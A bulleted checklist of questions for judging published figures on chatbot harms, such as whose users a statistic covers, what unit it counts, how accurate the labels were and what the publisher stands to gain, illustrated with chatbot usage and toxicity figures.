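- Which population does it describe? When OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60%, its figures became a weaker guide to chatbot users in general, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out. Google had released no comparable figure on suicidal conversations for Gemini by May 2026.
- Is it a share of people, accounts, conversations, messages or images?
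- What period does it cover, and does one incident in that time put a person in the count?
- What did the label measure? In the shared chats that Yan and colleagues collected, Grok generally had the highest share of toxic conversations, but Claude had the highest average toxicity score from one of the tools.
- How often was the label wrong, in each direction, on data like this? The same collection contained toxic user messages in 6.8% or 9.7% of conversations, depending on the detector.
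- Who was left out, and how many were they?
- Who published the figure, and what did they stand to gain? A provider benefits from a low one, while a company that sells protection against misuse benefits from a high one.
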